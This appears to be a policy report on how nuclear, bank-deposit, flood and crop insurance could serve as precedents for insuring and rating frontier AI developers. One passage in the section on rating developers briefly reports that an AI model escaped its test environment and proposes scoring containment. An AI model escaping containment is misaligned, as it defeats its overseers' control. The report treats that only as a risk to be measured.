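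At first the Institute sent its written reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report could do to them. The Institute then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, its chief executive, testified in 2010 that this had made discussions more open. Ellis was not a neutral witness, but Rees's reading of the earlier reports supports him.

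The founders first wanted a board of outsiders, but they gave up the idea because the industry would not have accepted such a board's authority. Executives of the member companies have run the board instead.

Only the Commission can order a plant to close, but the Institute has pressed owners to shut plants, delay restarts and replace managers. Its best-known success is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that belonged to Philadelphia Electric. The Institute found that managers were not enforcing standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. Its president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives privately, with little result. The Institute then convened an industry panel, which criticized senior management so harshly that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes.

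Taylor and Wolak's account of Peach Bottom leaves out the regulator. The Commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, and the plant had been closed for about a year when the managers left. The Institute was pressing a company that was already losing money every day and needed the government's permission to restart.

### What the insurer does with a rating

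Since Three Mile Island the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, so that the owner can afford to stabilize and clean up the plant after an accident. Only NEIL sells it. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the Commission the 2014 policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors where he was finance manager. For a premium of $4,785,000, NEIL covered up to $1.5 billion of damage from one accident. The policy linked the cover to the plant's conduct in several ways:

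| Event | Consequence under the 2014 policy |
|---|---|
| The Institute puts the plant in category five | The operator must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an extra premium |
| The Institute suspends or cancels the operator's membership | The policy ends automatically if the operator fails to tell NEIL within five business days |
| The plant breaks one of NEIL's mandatory safety standards | NEIL may raise the premium or the deductible, or suspend cover for the property concerned |
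| NEIL finds a dangerous condition | NEIL may ask the operator to stop using the equipment, and may suspend cover at once if it refuses |
| The Commission orders a shutdown | NEIL may suspend cover |

Under the policy, only the worst rating triggered a surcharge. NEIL sets its basic premiums from a separate manual, where the better ratings may also count. The policy didn't state the size of the surcharge, but even a large one would have been small compared with the plant's income. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the low end of the typical wholesale prices Taylor and Wolak give, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells $1.2 million of electricity a day. Doubling the South Texas premium would have cost about as much as four days' sales from one reactor.

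The threat of losing cover matters more. Devanney says an American plant outside the Institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The 2014 terms were a little looser, since the policy ended automatically only if the operator hid the loss of its membership. But NEIL's board could cancel any policy on sixty days' notice, and an operator that lost its cover would have had nowhere else to buy it.

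NEIL can also bill its members after an accident. In 2014 its board could demand up to ten times the annual premium, which came to $47.85 million for South Texas. Unlike the flat charge under Price-Anderson, this charge is proportional to each member's premium, including any surcharge, so a badly run plant would pay more for another member's accident. If the board called for three years' premium, South Texas would owe $14.4 million, or $17.2 million if a surcharge had already raised its premium by a fifth.

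Captive International, a trade publication, reports that NEIL has never used this power, although members must hold an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral in case it does. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001), written for the same Texas plant, set the multiple at five rather than ten.

### Did reactors become safer?

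The industry's record improved a great deal after 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They also cite a 1996 study in which Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. The Institute's index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

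The finding about shutdowns is the most useful, because pressure on the worst plants should produce that pattern. Closer attention from the Commission, which changed its own oversight in the same years, would produce it too, and the worst plants may partly have drifted back toward the average on their own. Higher output is weaker evidence of safety, since regulators and electricity markets were also giving owners new financial reasons to keep their reactors running. Experienced companies were also taking over plants, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time Taylor and Wolak wrote. The index is not independent evidence, because it comes from the organization whose success it would demonstrate.

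Every American plant joined the Institute, so there is no group of uninspected plants to compare with the rest. Rees showed how the Institute changed managers' behavior at particular companies, but his method can't measure how much of the industry's improvement the Institute caused. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, finds that premiums for liability and property cover are related to measures of nuclear safety. Premiums may have made operators more careful, but the same relationship would appear if insurers charged less as plants improved for other reasons.

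Trout (2026) goes further than this evidence allows in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writing that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than an order of magnitude, "in no small part thanks to insurers." The fall may be real, but nobody has isolated the insurers' part in it. Peer review also did not catch everything, as it had been running for more than twenty years when workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

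Some commentators argue that the Commission leaves much of its oversight to the Institute and often adopts its standards, so the Commission may also depend on the Institute. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University, summarizing a private roundtable, reported that developments over the past year had challenged the Commission's independence and that the Institute could publicly support a strong regulator. If the Commission weakens, the Institute's record over the next few years should show more clearly how much it can do by itself.

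### A mutual owned by AI developers

Trout wants frontier developers to insure one another against catastrophic losses through a mutual, with premiums that depend on each member's risk and level of activity. He sees a free-rider problem in safety research. A company that pays for it bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit, so each would rather let the others pay, even though a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. An insurer that covers the whole group gains from every accident it prevents, so it has a reason to fund the research and press careless members to improve.

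Without a mutual, he expects the largest companies to rely on captive insurers, which depend too much on their parent companies to restrain them. If developers won't form a mutual voluntarily, he suggests that the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and push insurers into a joint company that has to offer it.

Trout and colleagues also include a developers' mutual in their three-layer design, and they advise ordinary insurers to exclude losses that spread across many customers when a model provider fails. If insurers take that advice, the mutual will start out covering the losses that other insurers refuse.

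Nuclear insurance is only a partial precedent for a mutual of AI developers, which would have to set individual prices for harm to outsiders. NEIL charges its members different prices, but only for damage to their own plants. The operators' retrospective premiums cover harm to the public, but at a flat rate.

Trout's best evidence that private insurers can price disasters is an estimate from the 1970s. Insurers then put the frequency of serious reactor accidents at roughly one in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate. That is a good argument for having people with money at stake judge the risk, although one estimate checked against very few accidents can't prove much. Trout also credits the figure to insurers in general, so it doesn't show what a mutual would have estimated.

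### Five competitors in one room

In 1979 a utility in Ohio had almost nothing to gain from the troubles of one in Florida, because each sold electricity in its own territory. Prices were also regulated, so taking risks brought little extra profit. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a few months' lead can be worth billions of dollars. If a rating could delay a rival's release, developers would have a reason to rate that rival poorly. They might also rate one another too generously, because in a group of five they would take turns as inspector, and a gentle review might earn one in return.

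NEIL relies on having many members to settle disputes. An operator that disagrees with the insurer can ask for a review by five employees of other member companies. If a similar insurer had only five AI developers as members, the panel would need someone from each of the complainant's four competitors and a second person from one of them.

Borrowing engineers would be harder as well. A nuclear engineer who visits another plant may learn a better way to maintain a pump, which benefits everyone. An engineer from OpenAI who spent a month testing an unreleased Anthropic model would learn things Anthropic spends heavily to hide. The mutual could instead hire permanent staff and bar them from working for a member for some time after they leave. NEIL already uses its own engineers and contractors to prevent losses. But a mutual with five customers would have to outbid them for staff.

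The Institute's practice suggests a partial answer to the secrecy problem. The company's chief executive gets the full report, other members see only a numerical rating, and the insurer has a contractual right to be told of the worst rating. A government backstop could also use ratings, but it would need a way to check them. The detailed reports might be hard to protect once the government had them, although a federal court did allow the Commission to withhold reports that the Institute had given it.

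Trout thinks antitrust law is manageable. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields insurers from much of it, though not if they organize a boycott, so in his view a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. But the Act protects "the business of insurance", and much of what the mutual would do might not count. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover an insurer's use of a peer review committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. Having developers inspect one another's models looks similar.

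The rule against arbitrary exclusion may not help a newcomer much, either, because established companies could write safety standards that only large companies can afford and apply them equally to everyone. If the law made insurance compulsory, the mutual would in effect decide who may compete with its owners. Congress could reduce both problems by explicitly exempting the mutual and requiring a public agency to approve its standards, but the agency would then need much of the expertise that the mutual was meant to supply.

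### Who gains from a low estimate

All the members would like the mutual to conclude that frontier AI is fairly safe, since that would keep premiums down and help them with regulators. The usual reply is that underestimating the risk would hurt the members themselves, because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents. With only five members, that is a serious threat, since a $20 billion accident at one would cost each of the others $3.9 billion.

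The reply is mostly right for the layer of losses that the industry itself covers. If the mutual collects too little in advance, its members have to make up the difference later, so a low estimate only delays payment. A young company that expects either to dominate the market or to disappear may still prefer to pay later, so a developers' mutual would need something like NEIL's rule on credit ratings and collateral. With each member owing billions, the collateral could be very expensive.

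The reply fails for losses above $20 billion, which the government would pay. Suppose each of the five developers has the same chance of causing a $30 billion accident. The group's pure premium for the government's layer is $50 million a year if that annual chance is one in a thousand, and $500 million if it is one in a hundred. A mutual that reported the lower chance when the higher one was true would save its members $450 million a year, and taxpayers would bear the loss.

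Outside insurers could provide some check. ANI runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's American property risks, so companies that don't own reactors stand to lose money if NEIL misjudges those risks. A government could likewise require a developers' mutual to pass part of its risk to reinsurers, then compare their price with the mutual's. But reinsurers might refuse to quote a price for the largest losses.

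The mutual's judgment would be more credible on which members are riskier than on how risky they all are. When members pay in proportion to their rated risk, an undeserved good rating for one raises the bills of the others, who have the expertise to object. No member has a similar reason to object when the whole group's risk is rated too low. The government could therefore let the mutual divide the charge for the backstop among developers, and have someone with no stake in the industry set the total.

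## Bank examiners' ratings in deposit insurance premiums

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays each customer's deposits up to $250,000. Banks fund the insurance through premiums, which since 1993 have depended partly on scores that government examiners give each bank. The FDIC has used these scores long enough for researchers to check the results. Nuclear power also has public inspectors, but nobody uses their findings to charge for the losses left to Congress.

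### The CAMELS rating

Examiners score a bank on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS. Capital adequacy concerns the owners' money available to absorb losses. Asset quality depends mostly on whether borrowers will repay. Management covers the directors, the executives and their control of risk. Earnings and liquidity mean profit and ready cash, and sensitivity to market risk means how much the bank would lose if interest rates or other prices moved. Each component gets a score from 1, the best, to 5. The examiners then use their judgment to choose an overall, or composite, rating on the same scale, rather than simply averaging the six scores.

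Regulators introduced the system in 1979 and added the sensitivity component in 1996. It now covers more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC share the examination of state-chartered banks with state agencies. Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination every twelve months, or every eighteen for sound banks with less than $3 billion in assets. Examiners work in the largest banks all year.

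The FDIC often bases a bank's premium on another agency's rating of the bank. If a Federal Reserve examiner rates the bank too generously, the FDIC collects too little and still pays if the bank fails. A government would create the same split between examiner and insurer if one agency examined AI developers and the Treasury carried the risk.

Ratings are confidential, so banks generally cannot dispute them in public, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out. Depositors and journalists also cannot tell whether an examiner has been too lenient.

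### From a score to a premium

The FDIC charges a yearly rate in basis points, or hundredths of 1%, on roughly a bank's total assets minus its shareholders' funds. For banks with less than $10 billion in assets that have had insurance for at least five years, it uses a formula. LegalFix's *Section 327.16*, a copy of the rule, describes it in words:

rate = uniform amount + the sum of (multiplier × measure) over eight measures

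Seven of the measures come from the bank's accounts: its capital, profit, overdue loans, foreclosed property, loan mix, growth and use of deposits bought through brokers. The eighth is a weighted average of the examiners' six component scores. Capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20%, and the other three for 10% each, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 327*, which reproduces the method behind the formula.

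The composite rating then sets a minimum and maximum rate. Under the schedule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank pays 5 to 18 basis points before adjustments if its composite is 1 or 2, 8 to 32 if it is 3, and 18 to 32 if it is 4 or 5. The Kansas City Fed confirms that the overall range of 5 to 32 still applied in mid-2026.

Two hypothetical banks each have $5 billion subject to the premium and a score of 2 on everything. One has strong accounts and the other has weaker ones. Examiners then lower each bank's management and composite scores to 3. Each bank's weighted average score rises from 2 to 2.25. The formula multiplies that average by about 1.5, so the increase adds about 0.4 basis points.

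| | Strong accounts | Weaker accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Formula result before the downgrade | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Yearly premium before | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Formula result after | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Minimum for a composite of 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Rate the bank pays | 8 | 10.4 |
| Yearly premium after | $4.0 million | $5.2 million |
| Yearly premium if the composite fell to 4 | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |

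The downgrade costs the strong-looking bank $1.5 million a year and the weaker one about $200,000. Examiners affect the price mainly through the minimum rates, and mostly at banks whose accounts still look healthy. This makes sense if the examiners have found something the accounts don't yet show, but it also gives the banks that look healthiest the most reason to dispute a downgrade. The new price applies from the date of the rating change.

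The FDIC rates larger banks with a scorecard that combines measures of how their loans and funding would hold up under stress with a weighted average of examiners' ratings, which makes up 30% of the main score. The FDIC can also raise or lower the total by up to 15 points on its own judgment. Examiners' actual share is somewhat larger than 30%, because one of the financial measures counts loans that either the bank or its regulator has marked as doubtful.

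In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to raise the threshold between the two methods to $30 billion, which would move 76 banks to the small-bank formula, S&P Global reports. Together with rate cuts, the changes would reduce the industry's premiums by about $4 billion a year, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association.

### How closely the premium follows the risk

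Behind the formula is a statistical model of which small banks failed within three years, fitted on failures from 1986 to 2014. In that period well over two thousand American banks and savings institutions failed. The model adds up the same eight measures with a constant to get a number, *Z*, and converts it into a probability:

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Z*))

The FDIC's rate rises linearly with *Z*, not with this probability. In the example that accompanies the rule, the rate in basis points is 26.751 + 3.734 × *Z*, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 30. A bank reaches the minimum when *Z* is −6.36, a 0.17% chance of failure within three years, and the maximum when *Z* is 0.87, a chance of about 70%. A bank at the maximum is therefore about 400 times as likely to fail as one at the minimum but pays only ten times the rate.

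If a failure costs the FDIC a fifth of the amount on which the bank's premium is charged, and the three-year risk is spread evenly, the pure premium (the expected yearly loss) would be about 1 basis point for the safest bank and about 470 for the riskiest. No bank could pay 4.7% of its assets every year, and charging that much would cause the failure the insurer wants to avoid. So the safest banks pay more than their expected cost, and the weakest pay a small fraction of theirs.

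The FDIC's model divides the total bill among banks but doesn't set its size. The FDIC chose the model's two constants so that small banks together would pay about as much as under the previous schedule. The size of the bill follows from the fund the FDIC wants to hold, which by law should be at least 1.35% of insured deposits. A government could divide an AI insurance bill the same way without knowing the true chance of a catastrophe. Setting the total would take very different evidence, since the 1.35% target rests on long experience of bank failures.

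Politics has also affected how much the FDIC collects in total. A few years after risk-based premiums began, Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks once its fund had reached a certain size. For almost ten years, only a small number of banks paid risk-based premiums, and most of the industry had free insurance during good years, when a fund is easiest to build.

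### Whether ratings predict failure

Examiners' ratings seem to contain information that banks' accounts lack. In the Federal Register (2026), the regulators cite a 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, which found that ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. The regulators were proposing to change the ratings, so they had little reason to exaggerate how good the existing ones were.

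Examiners' information becomes less useful with age, though. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found in 1998 that a statistical model using a bank's published accounts usually predicted its survival better than its rating did if examiners had not visited for more than two quarters. Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez concluded in 1999 that an examination still added useful information for six to twelve quarters. Both can be right, because an old rating may predict less well than fresh accounts and still improve a forecast that uses both. The FDIC's model accepts ratings up to 24 months old. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, a 24-month-old rating would predate a 64-fold increase in that length.

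Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent failure of the system. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, and it failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates in 2022 reduced their value. According to the Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, examiners rated the bank satisfactory through 2021 and lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022. They also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed first. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers.

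Examiners noticed about seven months before the bank failed that it was badly run, but they were too slow to lower its rating for the specific risk. A higher premium would have made little difference. The FDIC first estimated its loss at about $20 billion. At the top initial rate of 32 basis points, a bank with $200 billion subject to the premium pays $640 million a year, so covering that loss would take about 31 years of maximum premiums.

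Ratings also depend on who gives them. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who later partly reversed the downgrades. Because the schedule decided who examined a bank and when, this gap is unlikely to come from state examiners getting healthier banks. In states with more lenient examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government bailout money.

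The study attributed the leniency to the weight state examiners gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to thinner resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners go easy on banks to win jobs there. In another paper that year, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used bank regulators' published résumés to track such job moves. More regulators left for private employers when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks rewarded leniency. Banks may want people who understand strict rules. But résumés don't show what happened in a particular examination, and the data could miss a large effect at a few banks.

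The more worrying finding for an AI backstop is that local officials were lenient without any obvious personal gain. Officials who fear losing their state's only large AI laboratory might also be lenient.

### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

Regulators are narrowing what a rating measures. The Federal Reserve revised its separate ratings for the largest institutions, and the agencies began removing reputational damage from their frameworks, according to KPMG's *Proposed Revisions to the CAMELS Rating System* (2026). In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting which problems examiners may formally require banks to fix. They finalized the rule in August 2026, and it took effect on November 2. Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations," according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026),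 but the bank doesn't have to correct them or show them to its board.

The change to CAMELS itself came from a council of regulators, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). It published a proposal in May 2026 and final revisions on December 4. The May proposal affected the management score most:

- Examiners would no longer give management "special consideration" when choosing the composite rating.
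- Weak risk management would generally justify a management score of 3 or worse only if it produced "material financial risk." Unreliable reports, failure to safeguard assets or serious lawbreaking could still justify one.
- Examiners would stop scoring how well managers respond to auditors and supervisors, or whether the bank has people ready to succeed them.
- Poor risk management alone could not support a composite of 4 unless the bank's finances had visibly worsened or it faced material financial risk.

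The regulators had found that the management rating influenced the composite rating most from 2000 to 2025, particularly in recent years. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reported that they wanted ratings to put material financial risks ahead of policies, procedures and documentation. The regulators also cited research showing that downgraded banks lent less. If some of those downgrades were about paperwork, they reduced lending to businesses without good reason.

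Clifford Rossi argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that regulators would miss clear signs of future trouble if they scrutinized management less. Silicon Valley Bank is evidence for his view, because examiners lowered its management score before its financial scores. Supporters of the change could answer that the bank's exposure to interest rates was a material financial risk, so examiners could have given it the same management score under the new wording. But examiners would have had to recognize that risk at the time, and they left their score for it unchanged, which suggests they hadn't fully recognized it.

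*Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposed CAMELS rule left "material financial risk" undefined. The regulators conceded that the new definitions might make ratings less informative, though they thought this unlikely.

The rewrite also affects the premium formula, because the FDIC fitted its model to scores that examiners gave under older definitions. If examiners now give fewer management scores of 3, the same multiplier will apply to scores with a different meaning, and some riskier banks will pay less until the FDIC estimates the model again. The agencies may also adopt the new system at different times, since the FFIEC (2026) can only recommend it to its members. The OCC's examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts its own changes, according to Newsroom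 America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). For a while, two similar banks could pay different premiums because they have different examiners.

### Six scores for an AI developer

No government rates frontier AI developers the way examiners rate banks. If one did, it could start with the components of the bank ratings, though some would need new content.

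| Component | What a bank examiner asks | What an examiner could ask an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | How large a loss could the owners absorb? | Could it pay its share of an accident, and with what collateral? |
| Asset quality | Will borrowers repay? | What harm could its models do, and do their safeguards hold when testers attack them? |
| Management | Do the executives control risk? | Have they delayed a release after bad test results, and do they fix the faults that outsiders report? |
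| Earnings | Can profit rebuild the bank's capital? | How badly does it need the revenue from its next model? |
| Liquidity | Could it meet sudden withdrawals? | How quickly could it detect a dangerous model and shut it down everywhere? |
| Sensitivity | What would a change in interest rates cost? | How many customers would one flaw reach at the same time? |

The developer's list needs a seventh component for security and containment, because thieves could steal a model and a model could escape its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July. Capital would be the easiest to score, since accountants already know how to measure it. Scoring safeguards and containment would require technical testers, whom banking agencies don't employ.

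Weighting the components would be much harder than choosing them. The FDIC can estimate how much a poor management score raises the chance of failure because it has thousands of banks to compare. Mondaq's *FDIC Issues Proposal On Bank Merger Transactions* (2026) puts the number of banks and savings associations at about 4,500. Five AI developers would take a decade to accumulate 50 company-years of experience, which the banking industry accumulates in about four days. If none of the five had a catastrophe, there would be no catastrophes in the data to fit a model like the FDIC's.

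The FDIC has faced a mild version of this problem. Because healthy banks so rarely failed, its earlier formula estimated the chance that a bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 would fall to 3 or worse within a year, and used this as a stand-in for the chance of failure (FDIC 2016). An AI insurer could likewise predict serious security breaches or escapes from testing, which happen more often than disasters.

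Using rating downgrades in place of bank failures has two weaknesses. First, a formula that predicts downgrades is predicting what examiners will think, so the premium will miss any risk that examiners collectively overlook. Second, banks have failed often enough over the decades to check whether downgrades preceded the failures, but nobody could yet check whether the AI developers with the most small breaches are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe. A careful developer might even report more breaches because it looks for them.

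Without failure data, officials or outside experts would have to choose the weights by judgment. The resulting scores could still be good enough to divide a bill among five companies if everyone treated them as a ranking and not as probabilities. Treating a developer's score of 3 as a particular chance of catastrophe would make the price seem more precise than the evidence justified.

### Candor when a score costs money

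Nuclear inspectors softened their written criticism merely because the whole industry would read it. A bank's rating directly affects its finances, though the premium is probably not the largest effect. A bank that earns 1% on $5 billion in assets makes $50 million a year, so the extra $1.5 million in the example is about 3% of its profit. A downgrade can also restrict mergers and expansion, which may cost the bank much more. It's therefore hard to tell from banking how much the premium alone would discourage an honest score.

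The stakes could be higher in AI. In the invented example at the start of this report, an examiner who moved a developer from the lower odds of an accident to the higher would cost it $90 million a year, on evidence that its lawyers could easily dispute. Minimum rates like the FDIC's would add to the pressure, because a one-step change in the composite rating can raise the price sharply. If the premium rose smoothly with the component scores, developers would have less reason to contest any single step.

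Companies can also lobby over the definitions, which takes less effort than arguing over each score. When the FDIC was redesigning its small-bank formula in 2015, the ABA (2015) asked it to give a measure of capital less weight for well-capitalized banks, a group that then included 99.9% of the industry. The industry also complained that management counted for too much. Such complaints can be correct, and the ABA reasonably argued that the formula already counted capital elsewhere. But it would be much easier for five AI developers to agree on which questions they want examiners to leave out than for a bank trade group, which represents thousands of members with different interests.

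Having two separate teams take turns examining each developer would help to expose leniency, because officials could compare the teams' scores, as Agarwal and his coauthors did for banks. Examining five developers every six months would produce ten scores a year, so it might take several years to tell leniency from ordinary disagreement. Officials could get an answer sooner by having both teams examine the same developer independently and share their scores only afterwards.

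Developers might also be less candid, because a company that expects each disclosed fault to raise its premium will want to disclose fewer. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a small reward for sharing information. Large banks could lower their rates by as much as one basis point by taking steps to share what the FDIC would need to manage and sell them after a failure. For a bank assessed on $200 billion, that is up to $20 million a year. An AI backstop could offer a similar discount to developers that gave examiners early access to unreleased models, and let them keep it even if the examiners found problems.

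## Private companies that run federal flood and crop insurance

Unlike the FDIC, which deals directly with the banks it insures, the federal flood and crop insurance programs use private companies as servicing agents. These companies sell policies and handle claims, while the government carries most or all of the risk. Stetler cites both programs as precedents for insuring frontier AI. A government without the staff to assess AI developers might similarly hire a large reinsurer, since reinsurers already employ actuaries and engineers. But the agents in the flood and crop programs do very little of the risk assessment.

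### Who does which task

Private flood insurance was rare when Hurricane Betsy struck the Gulf Coast in 1965. Three years later Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now runs. At first a pool of private insurers shared the financial risk with the government, but that partnership ended in 1977 after a dispute over who controlled the program. Since 1983 most policies have come through private insurers called Write Your Own companies, which now number about fifty. They issue the federal policy under their own names but bear none of the flood losses.

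About a dozen private companies sell federal crop insurance. They share gains and losses with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government corporation that the Department of Agriculture's Risk Management Agency runs. A one-year contract, the Standard Reinsurance Agreement, sets the terms.

| Task | Flood | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | FEMA admits communities that adopt its flood maps and building standards | Companies must accept every eligible farmer in a state where they sell |
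| Price | FEMA | The federal corporation |
| Monitoring | FEMA, which can suspend a community that stops enforcing the standards | Companies, which inspect fields and check farmers' records |
| Losses that hit many customers at once | FEMA, by borrowing from the Treasury or buying reinsurance | Mostly the federal corporation |
| Claims | Companies, following FEMA's manuals | Companies, following federal procedures |

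The flood program's admission rule applies to towns and counties because they control where people build. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, nobody in a suspended community can buy a federal policy. An AI backstop could likewise set its conditions for whoever controls the danger, which would usually be the developer rather than the thousands of businesses that use its models.

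In the crop program, "underwriting" has a narrower meaning. The Risk Management Agency's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (2026), in force since July 1, defines it as the company's check that a policy meets the terms of eligibility and coverage. Companies can't refuse farmers they consider careless or charge them more, and they can't offer rebates to careful ones.

### A flat share of the flood premium

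FEMA's *WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement* (2026), the flood companies' contract for the 2027 fiscal year, lets a company keep 15% of its premiums to pay insurance agents and brokers. The company also keeps a percentage for its other running costs, equal to the average percentage of premiums that insurers spend on such costs for five kinds of property insurance, including homeowners' policies. Together, the two allowances have been roughly 30% of premiums in recent years. FEMA may add a bonus for companies that meet its marketing goals, up to 2% of all the companies' premiums, and it separately reimburses the cost of handling claims.

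The companies pay claims with federal money. If that money runs out, FEMA must tell them to stop paying until it has more, and they don't have to use their own. A company earns $150 toward commissions on a $1,000 policy whether the right premium for the house's flood risk was $1,000 or $5,000. Companies may even do better when FEMA's prices are too low, because cheap policies are easier to sell.

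According to *FEMA retreats from disaster response* (Lucas, 2026), FEMA launched a tool in October 2026 that lets it sell some flood insurance without brokers. Help with selling policies matters when there are millions of homes to reach, but it would be almost no use to an AI backstop with five customers.

### Shared gains and losses on crops

Crop insurers have their own money at stake. A company has about a month after the sales deadline to place each policy in one of two funds. In the Commercial Fund, it keeps 35% of the premium and losses, or more if it chooses. In the Assigned Risk Fund, it keeps 20% and passes the rest to the government. In each state, it can put policies worth up to 75% of its premium into the Assigned Risk Fund.

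The government then takes part of whatever gain or loss the company has kept. Its share of losses grows as they mount, and it pays everything beyond five times the premium. Suppose a company has $100 million of premium from Texas farmers in each fund and has chosen to keep all of the business in the Commercial Fund:

| Claims as a share of premium | Result for $100 million of policies | Company's part, Commercial Fund | Company's part, Assigned Risk Fund |
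|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40 million gain | $36.1 million gain | $1.7 million gain |
| 150% | $50 million loss | $21.3 million loss | $0.8 million loss |
| 300% | $200 million loss | $41.5 million loss | $2.1 million loss |

A final adjustment passes 6.5% of the company's overall gain or loss to the government. In five Corn Belt states, companies keep less of the gains and more of the losses than they do elsewhere.

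The company keeps about nine-tenths of the gain in the good year but bears only about a fifth of the loss in the worst one. If years with claims at 60% and 140% of premium were equally likely, the policies would break even, but the company would average a profit of about $9.6 million a year in the Commercial Fund, which the government would supply. The government also pays the company 18.5% of the premium toward expenses on a common type of policy that protects farmers' revenue, and 21.9% on many others, subject to an overall cap.

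Choosing a fund is the one point in either program where a servicing agent regularly uses its own judgment about risk. *Weather-Based Adverse Selection and the U.S. Crop Insurance Program* (Ker and McGowan, 2000) found that a company could make significant profits from this choice at the government's expense. Federal rates did not change with El Niño forecasts, so a company could use the forecasts to decide which Texas wheat policies to keep. It would have judged the risk well, but used that judgment to leave the government with the worse policies. The federal corporation can see which policies go into which fund, however, and could treat the choice as a hint that federal rates are wrong.

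### Where the prices come from

FEMA overhauled its flood insurance prices in 2021 with the help of the actuarial firm Milliman and commercial models that simulate floods. Before that, customers in the same flood zone paid about the same. The new method, Risk Rating 2.0, accounts for a home's elevation, distance from water and rebuilding cost. CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance* reports that average premiums then rose and that Texas lost 45,000 policies in a year, about 7% of its total. Several senators want the old system back, but a review council that President Trump set up recommended keeping the new one.

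Companies that sell flood insurance had no financial stake in whether the new prices were accurate. FEMA hired contractors to provide the expertise, and officials, who answer to Congress, kept the final decision. An AI backstop could divide the work in the same way, with one firm estimating risk and another settling claims.

In the crop program, anyone may submit a new kind of policy, with proposed rates, to the board of the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. Independent actuaries and underwriters review it before the board decides, and the government can reimburse the cost of developing an approved policy. Crop Revenue Coverage, which a private insurer submitted in the 1990s, protected farmers against falling prices as well as poor harvests, and revenue policies later became the most common kind. Companies don't have to sell a policy approved this way, but one that does must offer it in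 every state where the policy is approved and the company does business.

Letting outsiders submit rating methods for independent review would suit AI better than the rest of the crop program. A university, an insurer or a testing company could submit a method for rating developers, and reviewers with no financial interest in it could look for mistakes. But crop reviewers can test a proposed rate against decades of harvest records. Reviewers of an AI method could check whether its reasoning and technical tests were sound, but not whether its prices matched past catastrophes.

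### Katrina, Sandy and the auditors

Many Write Your Own companies also sell homeowners' insurance, which usually covers wind damage but not floods. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the same company often had to decide how much of the damage to a house came from wind, which the company would pay for, and how much came from water, which the government would pay for. Two claims adjusters, Cori and Kerri Rigsby, accused State Farm of classifying wind damage as flood damage. In 2013 a federal jury found that State Farm had submitted a false flood claim for a house in Biloxi, Mississippi, and in 2016 the Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

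One house doesn't show how often this happened, and FEMA didn't have the data to work it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2007 that FEMA collected no information on the wind claims that companies had settled for the same properties, so FEMA couldn't tell whether it had paid only for flood damage.

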